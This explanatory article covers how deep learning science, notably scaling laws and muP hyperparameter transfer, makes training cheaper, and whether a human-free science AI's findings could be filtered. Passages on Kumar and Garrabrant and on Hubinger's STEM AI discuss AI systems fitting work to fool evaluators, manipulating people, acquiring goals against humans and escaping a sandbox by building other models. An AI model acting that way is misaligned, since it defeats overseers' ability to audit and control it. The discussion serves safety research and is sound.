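# How research explaining neural network training makes training cheaper, and whether a science AI's findings could be filtered

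## Background: training, training efficiency, and the proposal for a science AI that does not model people

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems from neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A computer finds these numbers through training, a long series of small corrections based on example data. Training the largest systems takes an enormous amount of computation. Engineers developed most of the methods by trial and error, and why the methods work so well is still largely an open question.

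Deep learning science studies why neural networks train, scale and generalize (do well on examples they never saw in training) as they do. It aims at understanding rather than a better product, but several of its findings have made networks cheaper to train, which means more powerful AI for the same money. This is a problem for people who want the research because it might help make AI safe. One proposal is to give the research to an AI that knows science and almost nothing about people, and to filter its findings so that those useful for safety are released and those that make training more efficient are withheld.

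### What happens in a training run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) splits a deep learning system into four parts: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function $f(x;\theta)$, which turns an input $x$ into an output. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network, and people use "weights" and "parameters" almost interchangeably. For a language model, the dataset is text, which a program first cuts into short words or pieces of longer ones, called tokens.

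Training aims to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. This average never reaches zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Researchers call the lowest average loss any model could reach the irreducible loss.

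The learning rule, in its simplest form, is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the rule moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far. If a weight stands at 0.50, its gradient is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.47. The computer estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, takes one step, and goes on to the next batch. With too high a learning rate the steps overshoot and the loss can blow up, while too low a rate wastes computation. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the researcher chooses and that training does not learn from data. An optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight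 changes; the formula above is the plainest one.

A simple rule gives the amount of computation in a run:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens the network trains on, and $C$ is the total number of FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on real numbers. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, added up over two passes through the network. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming signal and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about four, because at every layer the computer has to find how the loss depends on the signals and also how it depends on the weights. A network with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs $6 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2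 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, which takes about 33 hours on a chip that sustains $10^{15}$ operations a second.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out some smaller computations. For designs that use only some of their weights on each token, $N$ has to mean the weights in use. The rule also covers only a single run, not the trial runs before it. It is mainly useful for showing that the same compute budget can go toward a larger network or more text, in any proportion.

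### Measuring a better method

An improvement in training is naturally measured by the computation it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this measure precisely. Suppose two methods, A and A′, are compared on a fixed measure of performance, such as the loss on text that neither network saw in training. The compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A is the function $f$ for which A′, with computation $C/f(C)$, matches the performance A reaches with computation $C$. A method here can mean the architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, or the way the researcher divides a computation budget between parameters and tokens.

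The gain $f$ can change with the budget $C$, so the same method can help some developers more than others. Many discussions nevertheless treat $f$ as a single number. Suppose one new method has $f(C) = 2$ at every budget, which halves everybody's bill, and another has $f(C) = (C/10^{16})^{1/4}$.

| Budget for the old method (FLOPs) | Needed by the method with constant $f$ | Needed by the method with growing $f$ |
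|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | $5 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| $10^{20}$ | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{22}$ |

A laboratory limited to runs of $10^{16}$ FLOPs would adopt the constant method and discard the other, which saves nothing at that size. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs, the discarded method needs a hundredth of the compute that the old method needs. A gain that grows with the compute budget is called scale-dependent.

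Both patterns appear in experiments. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss (3.4 above the irreducible floor) and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one (2.5 above the floor). The gap between the optimizers Adam and SGD, by contrast, stayed roughly constant. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain rule above with the gradient computed on a small random batch. Adam adjusts the step for each weight using a running record of its past gradients.

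The reason for the growing gap is visible in the curves they fitted. For each design, the loss above the floor falls as a power of computation, $aC^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of budgets gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

where the primed symbols belong to the Transformer. If the exponents are the same, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant. With the measured exponents it grows as about $C^{0.28}$, so every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 3.6. That is very nearly the step from 7.9 to 29, and on the fitted curve the LSTM does need about a hundred times more computation to get from the easier loss to the stricter one.

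The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error when the curve is extended to a commercial budget. Comparisons also depend on how well each method is tuned. Researchers long thought SGD was far worse than Adam for Transformers, but later work with better settings found the difference to be very small. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better hyperparameters for LSTMs might likewise narrow the gap they measured.

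### From explanation to cheaper training

Simon and colleagues think that a real theory of training is coming, and they call it learning mechanics, after mechanics in physics. They are optimistic largely because researchers can record every weight, signal and gradient in a training run and repeat the experiment at will. The subject is hard because these parts interact in complex ways.

Researchers who want a theory of neural network training give practical reasons, such as better performance from the same computation and data, and less tuning. They also argue that a theory would help with safety, because governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI, and it is hard to regulate something that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could also support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes inside. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives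 a more specific reason. Developers try to align AI (to make its aims match what people intend) largely by choosing its training data. But a learning system can settle on a simple, less accurate solution over a complex, accurate one, and human values are complex. A developer who does not understand how data shapes the inside of a network may therefore get a simplistic and dangerous stand-in for the values the data was meant to convey.

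The practical reasons and the safety reasons call for much the same research, which is a problem because of capability spillover. Spillover occurs when research done to understand AI systems or make them safe also makes them more powerful or cheaper. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the prospects for alignment are poor without a science of artificial minds, but that such a science would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how the spillover happens, which varies.

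Some findings are themselves better training recipes. Researchers can take a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data, use a little calculus to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two, and apply the result immediately. Other papers offer only an explanation, which someone else later uses to build an optimizer. Findings can also speed up experiments. If a rule lets researchers tune hyperparameters on a small network and reuse them on a large one, they need fewer trials on large networks and can test more ideas in a year. The compute-equivalent gain does not include the compute saved on trials, because $C$ counts only the run that produces the finished network.

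One finding can lead to efficiency gains by more than one of these routes, and the route affects how easily someone could withhold those gains. An editor can cut a training recipe from a paper, but when an explanation's usefulness depends on what a reader later does with it, there is no particular sentence to cut.

### An AI that knows science and not people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) argues that safety researchers should put more effort into designing powerful AI that works without human models, which are an AI's internal representations of human thought, values or behaviour. Ramana Kumar, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, were writing about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. They noted that nearly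 all the engineering work on making such a system safe assumed that it would learn about people, including their preferences, what they approve of and how they behave.

Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and engineers test it on imaginary cities before they trust it with the real one. If the AI knows a great deal about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the engineers is decent evidence that the design is good. If the AI also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has, in effect, fitted it to the engineers' judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, so that the score reflects skill at tests more than knowledge of the material. They say the engineers have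 lost an independent audit. Leaving out human models does not restore it completely, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs and try again are still selecting for designs that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be much weaker.

They also worry that bugs are more dangerous in a system whose goals refer to people than in one that pursues an abstract puzzle, because an error as small as a flipped sign could make it pursue what people least want. In a harmless case, a code change at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward while researchers were tuning the language model GPT-2 to human ratings, and the model learned to write the sort of text that raters had been told to score lowest. An accurate model of people is also most of what a system needs to manipulate them, and a system that cares about human values gives other actors something to threaten. More speculatively,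 a good enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and predicting agents such as humans might produce agent-like parts inside the system, although the authors think the added risk from this is small.

Another reason to keep a science AI from modeling people is that a ban on the whole topic may be enforceable even if a ban on misusing it is not. With good enough tools, an overseer may be able to tell whether an AI is reasoning about physics or about people. It is much harder to tell whether its reasoning about people is honest or manipulative.

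Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (ways of looking inside a network) to make sure that it is not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. He thinks that the best such models, pushed to the limit, would probably acquire goals that set them against humans, and the hope is that the sandbox and the tools prevent this in practice. The sandbox is also imperfect, because a model that thinks only about science could build another model that thinks about other things. A human-free science AI is an AI trained only on science, mathematics and engineering so that it learns little about people.

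The most common objection to avoiding human models is that it gives up too much performance. An AI needs information about what people want before it can do what they want, and the systems with the most such information will be the most useful. Learning to reason from human writing is also far easier than learning to reason from scratch. Kumar and Garrabrant raised versions of this objection themselves. They wrote that it is unclear how to turn a vague wish into an exact specification without some model of the person wishing, or how a superb theorem prover would by itself lead to a better future. They added that information about people gets in anyway, since even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They did not regard their arguments as decisive, and advised choosing early between modeling people very well and not modeling them at all.

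Keeping a science AI from modelling people may also make it harder to oversee. If supervisors judge only its answers, it can reach them by any sort of reasoning, including reasoning they would find alarming. If they also give feedback on its reasoning, the AI will learn about people from that feedback. Developers trying to remove the risk of manipulation may therefore have to give up one of their better defences against strange reasoning. Withholding information about people may also fail to protect against a sufficiently capable system with goals of its own, which would have reason to find out about the humans around it and might do so quickly.

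These objections matter least for jobs that need no knowledge of people, and studying small neural networks on synthetic tasks looks like one. A short program generates the data for a synthetic task, such as adding two numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The AI proposes an explanation of how a small network learns the task, predicts what will happen under a different learning rate, trains the network and compares the result with its prediction. The data contains no text by or about people, and the experiment shows whether the prediction was right, however persuasive the write-up is. That comes close to the independent audit Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. Some human information would still get in if the AI read the research literature, which people wrote, but an AI without the literature would start far behind.

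The job also bears on Hubinger's most serious complaint about his own proposal. He wrote that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven plans that cannot do alignment work, because its safety depends on its not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI means aligning it with humans. A theory of how training shapes a network falls short of alignment, but human researchers could use it, which favours the idea. But Hubinger also feared that technology from a STEM AI would make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any likelier to be aligned. With protein folding or materials science, that danger is indirect. Here the AI would study AI training itself, and if it understood training well, it would know how to train AI more cheaply. Keeping people out of the data does not prevent this. The filter would have to, and whether any filter could depends on how closely explanations of training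 are tied to ways of making it cheaper in actual cases.

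## Scaling laws: how to split a training budget between model size and data

Of the research that explains training, scaling laws lead most directly to savings. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it, with constants that researchers fit to a large number of training runs. A team at OpenAI published a set of these laws in 2020, and developers used them to choose the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's largest language model at the time) and several later models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind fitted a different law and concluded that most of the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they had trained on. Developers could apply this correction at almost no cost, and it helped them about as much as doubling their computing budgets would have.

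### The best split for a fixed budget

The DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for a model of limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for limited text. The exponents set how fast each penalty shrinks. With $\alpha = 0.35$, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth and leaves the text penalty unchanged, so a developer who only enlarges the model soon gets little improvement for the money. No theory of learning yields this formula. Hoffmann and colleagues borrowed its form from a standard way of breaking down error in statistics. They fitted the five constants to results from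 over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

A fixed budget ties $N$ and $D$ together, because $6ND = C$. Substituting $D = C/6N$ leaves a loss that depends on $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As $N$ grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises, so somewhere there is a lowest point. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by $N$ gives the condition that holds there:

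$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, in other words, one percent more parameters lowers the size penalty by exactly as much as one percent less text raises the text penalty. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

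The two exponents on the budget add up to one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, model size and the amount of text both grow as the square root of the budget, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every run. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the text penalty shrinks faster as text is added, so model size should grow faster than the amount of text as the budget increases.

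The best split then depends on the constants, and the published ones turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from a scatter plot in the DeepMind paper, taking model size and computation from each point's position and the loss from its colour.

| | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Best $N$ grows as | Best $D$ grows as |
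|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | $C^{0.46}$ | $C^{0.54}$ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | $C^{0.51}$ | $C^{0.49}$ |

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published constants call for about 70 tokens per parameter and the refitted ones for about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it, so their fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the lead authors has since confirmed this. The clue was the suspiciously narrow range they reported for the exponent of $N$, 0.454 to 0.455. Establishing it would have taken some 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500. Rounding added to the error. The paper printed $\beta$ as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849, and at a hundred billion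 tokens the rounding inflates the text penalty by about 13 percent.

The recipe held up because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best split without the formula. For each of nine budgets, they trained models of many sizes, each on just enough text to use up the budget, and found a size at which the loss was clearly lowest. This best size grew as $N \propto C^{0.49}$. A second estimate, from the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each budget, gave $C^{0.50}$. Both estimates agree with the refit and support the rule of thumb that developers took from the paper, 20 tokens of text per parameter.

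GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its training budget was $6 \times 1.75 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the budget is $C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$, so the same compute would train a model of $\sqrt{C/120}$, or about 51 billion parameters, on about 1 trillion tokens. The refitted constants give nearly the same split, with 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens. The published constants give 31 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens.

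In the refitted formula, GPT-3's size penalty is 0.059 and its text penalty is 0.132, so it was clearly short of text. The smaller model's penalties are about 0.09 and 0.08. Its total loss is only slightly lower, at 1.992 against GPT-3's 2.009, but loss falls very slowly with computation. At the best split, the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, about 0.18 with the refitted constants, so halving it takes nearly fifty times the computation. Lowering it by 8 percent, as the smaller model does, is therefore equivalent to using about 1.6 times the computation.

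Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla, using about as much computation as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried, and the law has been called the Chinchilla law ever since.

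### Why the earlier law was wrong

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text only as $C^{0.27}$. Under this rule, a developer whose budget grows tenfold should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much text, whereas the Chinchilla rule multiplies both by about 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommended training very large models on a modest amount of text and stopping long before the loss levelled off. Both teams studied Transformers learning to predict the next token, so their disagreement needed an explanation, and a good one came only in 2024.

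Part of the discrepancy came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model has tables, called embeddings, with a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in their models). One table turns incoming tokens into signals, and another, or the same one again, is used to score every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left these weights out of $N$ and $C$ because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but it matters in a small one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) estimates that embeddings add about 5 percent to a model with a billion counted parameters, but make up half of the total in a model with 10 million and most of it in smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, but many of their runs used models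 with less than 100 million. As their models grew, the counted parameters grew faster than the total, so the best model size appeared to climb more steeply with the budget than it really did.

Pearce and Song checked this by assuming the Chinchilla law was true and simulating training runs with the model sizes and parameter-counting method that Kaplan and colleagues had used. They got an exponent for $N$ between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 they were trying to explain. They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

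Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) did the more demanding experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time. In total, they did over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. Each row of the table keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

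| Training setup | Exponent for best $N$ (two text collections) | Best tokens per parameter (second collection) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' settings | 0.86, 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the cost of the output layer | 0.70, 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60, 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57, 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52, 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

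Warmup is a stretch at the start of training during which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.57 billion tokens. That was as much text as a small model on a small budget should have seen in its entire run, so it had to train for longer than was ideal just to finish the warmup. As a result, small runs seemed to need a lot of text, and larger runs seemed to need hardly any more. The fixed number of tokens per step distorted the results in a similar way, because the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this second problem and corrected for it afterward, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73.

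Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected that the earlier team went wrong by using one learning-rate decay schedule for every run, however short. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run barely changes the exponent, and their final setup reproduces the Chinchilla law with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song's small experiments support the same conclusion. The two 2024 papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from the way model size and compute were counted. Pearce and Song consider this, together with the small scale, the main cause, while in Porian and colleagues' runs it accounts for a little under half of the gap. Porian and colleagues' result deserves more weight, because their models were up to two hundred times larger than Pearce and Song's, and because Pearce and Song's simulation assumes the Chinchilla law and so can't show what a bad warmup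 does to a real network.

All these mistakes are largest in small models and shrink as models grow, so they most affect people who do this kind of research on small networks to save money.

### How much computation the correction saved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the compute-equivalent gain at 1.75-fold for a training run the size of GPT-2's (2019) and 4-fold for one the size of the run that produced PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They calculated the lowest loss that Kaplan and colleagues' formula allows at each budget, then how much computation the Chinchilla formula needs to reach the same loss. In a stricter comparison, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula is true and calculated how much computation the best split would need to match a budget divided as Kaplan and colleagues advised. They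 found a 3.7-fold gain at what they call 2023 budgets, a small part of all the progress they count.

That budget is $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, about a twenty-fourth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 three years earlier, because it follows the trend for notable models in general and not for the largest ones. Gundlach and colleagues also used the rounded constants from the DeepMind paper, which have the faults that Besiroglu and colleagues had pointed out. The table gives the results of their formula at other budgets, with both the rounded and the refitted constants. Each split lists parameters and then tokens.

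| Budget (FLOPs) | Kaplan split | Best split (refitted constants) | Gain, rounded constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 50 million, 3.4 billion | 81 million, 2.1 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 850 million, 20 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 50 billion, 43 billion | 10 billion, 210 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ (GPT-3) | 510 billion, 100 billion | 53 billion, 990 billion | 11 | 5.4 |

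The two rules agree at a budget a little below $10^{19}$ FLOPs, and from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ choosing the wrong one wastes at most a fifth of the computation. Above that range, the waste keeps growing. The new rule's advantage therefore grows with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, but for a different reason. Developers following either rule train the same kind of network in the same way, but the old rule's split between model size and data moves further from the best one as the budget increases.

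The bottom row overstates what anyone lost in practice. Kaplan and colleagues' formula would have given GPT-3 510 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. OpenAI chose 175 billion and 300 billion, which is much closer to balance. Compared with OpenAI's split, the corrected one saves a factor of 1.6 with the refitted constants and 2.4 with the published ones. For PaLM, which was trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter, the factors are about 1.7 and 2.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers were following. A factor of two or three is a reasonable estimate of the saving for the models that developers actually trained. The larger figures apply to a developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues' formula exactly, at budgets far larger than those it had been tested on.

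### Practice since then

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. It does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so many developers now go well past it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares well-known models, including some small ones that their developers deliberately overtrained on far more text than the rule recommends to make them cheap to run.

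By the refitted formula, the best split for GPT-3's training budget is 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens. A model half that size needs about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 94 per parameter, to reach the same loss, and its training takes 26 percent more computation. But it then uses half as much computation for each token it processes. At two operations per parameter per token, the smaller model uses less computation overall once it has processed about 1.5 trillion tokens. Compute-equivalent gain counts only the training run, so by that measure a developer who chooses the smaller model has become less efficient.

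The right ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found, like Hoffmann and colleagues, that model size and the amount of text should grow roughly in proportion. Bi and colleagues also found that a model trained on higher-quality text needs fewer tokens per parameter.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of weights. A scaling law for such a model needs at least one more variable, the number of blocks. Clark and colleagues (2022) fitted such a law and found that extra blocks help less as models get larger. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that Clark and colleagues, like Kaplan and colleagues, had held the amount of training text fixed, and so may have underestimated the design. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the design and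 took their estimate of its gain over an ordinary Transformer, about twofold, from the literature.

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are less settled. In this stage, which follows the initial training on text (pretraining), a developer rewards the model for good answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, reports signs of similar regularities in both reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering, but no agreement on the form of the law. This matters because the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, at a much higher cost per answer, according to an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

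### Scaling laws as forecasts

Scaling laws are useful for safety work because a developer can fit the constants on cheap runs and predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it, which leaves time to prepare tests and safeguards. Kaplan and colleagues found that their power laws held over eight orders of magnitude in computation, and that the early part of a training curve was enough to predict roughly where a longer run would end. They also found that on kinds of text the models had not trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but otherwise fell in step with the loss on the training text.

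At the best split, the forecast is $L = E + KC^{-\kappa}$, where $K$ is a constant that follows from the others. With the refitted constants, a run with a hundred times GPT-3's budget would cut the loss above the floor from 0.175 to 0.077, and the total loss from 1.99 to 1.89. The same constants give both the forecast and the best split, so it is unclear whether a filter could release one without the other.

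Such a forecast depends on which scaling law is used. Kaplan and colleagues' law has no floor on the loss. It predicts that total loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$, so the same hundredfold increase in computation would reduce the loss by a fifth, compared with 5 percent under the refitted formula. Ho and colleagues found that the two laws have similar slopes between about $10^{19}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs but diverge outside that range. About 80 percent of the models whose training computation they knew fell between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$, so their data could hardly distinguish the two laws. A forecaster with only modest runs has the same problem, and the laws disagree at the larger scales being forecast.

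Better formulas may help. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer law on several sets of training runs. When both predicted the loss of models larger than those they were fitted to, the newer law's error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's in one comparison (0.47 against 1.48). At the furthest extrapolation, the newer law was about six times more accurate in one comparison and about as accurate as the Chinchilla formula in another. Hoffmann and colleagues were cautious about the Chinchilla formula, which they proposed. They saw signs that the best model size falls below a power law at large budgets, and they had only two comparable runs at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla.

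Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but people who worry about dangerous AI want to know what the model will be able to do. Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla is a direct but small test of how the two are connected, and there a difference in loss that looks negligible went with a large difference in ability. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Gopher scored 54.4 percent and Chinchilla 65.1 percent.

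The improvement was uneven, however. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than ten points on reading comprehension questions from high-school exams and by three on predicting the last word of a passage. It did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Its tendency to produce toxic text was almost the same as Gopher's. Chinchilla was also trained with a variant of the Adam optimizer and a slightly different mixture of text, so the comparison did not perfectly isolate the effect of changing the split between model size and data.

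Nobody could have predicted these scores from the loss formula, and informed forecasts were too low. A group of 73 competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent a year later, but Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022. Lu points out that the law relates changes in loss to changes in computation and does not predict how capable a model will be at a given budget. Most of the evidence for the law also comes from pretraining. If a developer then trains the model by reinforcement learning, a forecast of its pretraining loss covers only the starting point.

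## Hyperparameter transfer: tuning a small model and reusing the settings on a large one

A developer can use a scaling law to work out how large a model to train and how much text to train it on, but still has to choose the learning rate, the size of the random starting weights and several other settings. A bad choice can make the run fail outright. A developer who can pay for only one or two full runs of a large model can't train it many times with different settings and keep the best.

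Developers have long guessed the settings for large models from those of small ones, with mixed results. In one experiment with simple image classifiers, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the networks grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide, and the small network's best rate ruined the training of the largest. A reliable rule for adjusting the settings came from theory. In 2020 Greg Yang and Edward Hu, studying what happens to neural networks as they become infinitely wide, worked out how the starting weights and learning rates must change with width for every layer to keep learning. They called the result the maximal-update parameterization, or µP. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, used µP to choose settings for large models by tuning small ones.

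### Why the learning rate has to fall with width

The width $n$ of a network is the number of signals each layer passes to the next. Each output of a hidden layer is a sum over all of them:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Suppose every signal $x_i$ has a size of about 1. Before training, the weights are random, so about half the terms are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. The sum of $n$ such terms grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. If the weights start with a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ (a variance of $1/n$), then $y$ has a size of about 1 at any width.

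Training changes the sum in a different way. Adam divides each gradient by a running record of that gradient's usual size, so it changes every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, whether the gradient is large or small. The gradient for $w_i$ is $x_i$ times a number that is the same for all $n$ weights. The changes therefore line up with the signals, and for that input they all push $y$ in the same direction:

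$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta\,(|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|) \approx \eta n$$

The terms don't cancel, so the change grows as $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$. To keep it the same at every width, the learning rate has to fall as $1/n$.

Suppose a network of width 256 trains well with a learning rate of 0.001. One training step then shifts $y$ by about 0.26, a quarter of its usual size. In a network of width 4,096, the same learning rate shifts $y$ by about 4.1, which overwhelms what the layer was computing. Dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, brings the shift back to 0.26. The starting weights need to shrink only by a factor of 4, from about 1/16 to 1/64, because random terms partly cancel when added.

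This argument helps to explain choices that developers had already made by trial and error. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with Adam and had to lower the learning rate for the larger versions. Google trained every size of T5, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with the same hyperparameters. It used Adafactor, an optimizer that scales each update to the size of the weights. The weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the updates do too, which is closer to the required $1/n$ than Adam's updates are.

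The embedding weights, however, should keep the same learning rate as the network gets wider. Each token selects one row of the embedding table, so the signals it produces are single weights rather than sums, and one step changes them by $\eta$ at any width. The standard parameterization, which is the default in common software, uses one learning rate for the whole network, and at width 4,096 no value suits every layer. At 0.001 the hidden layers overshoot, while at 0.0000625 they don't, but the embeddings learn sixteen times too slowly. For this reason, a wide network under the standard parameterization does worse than one under µP even after a researcher has searched for its best learning rate.

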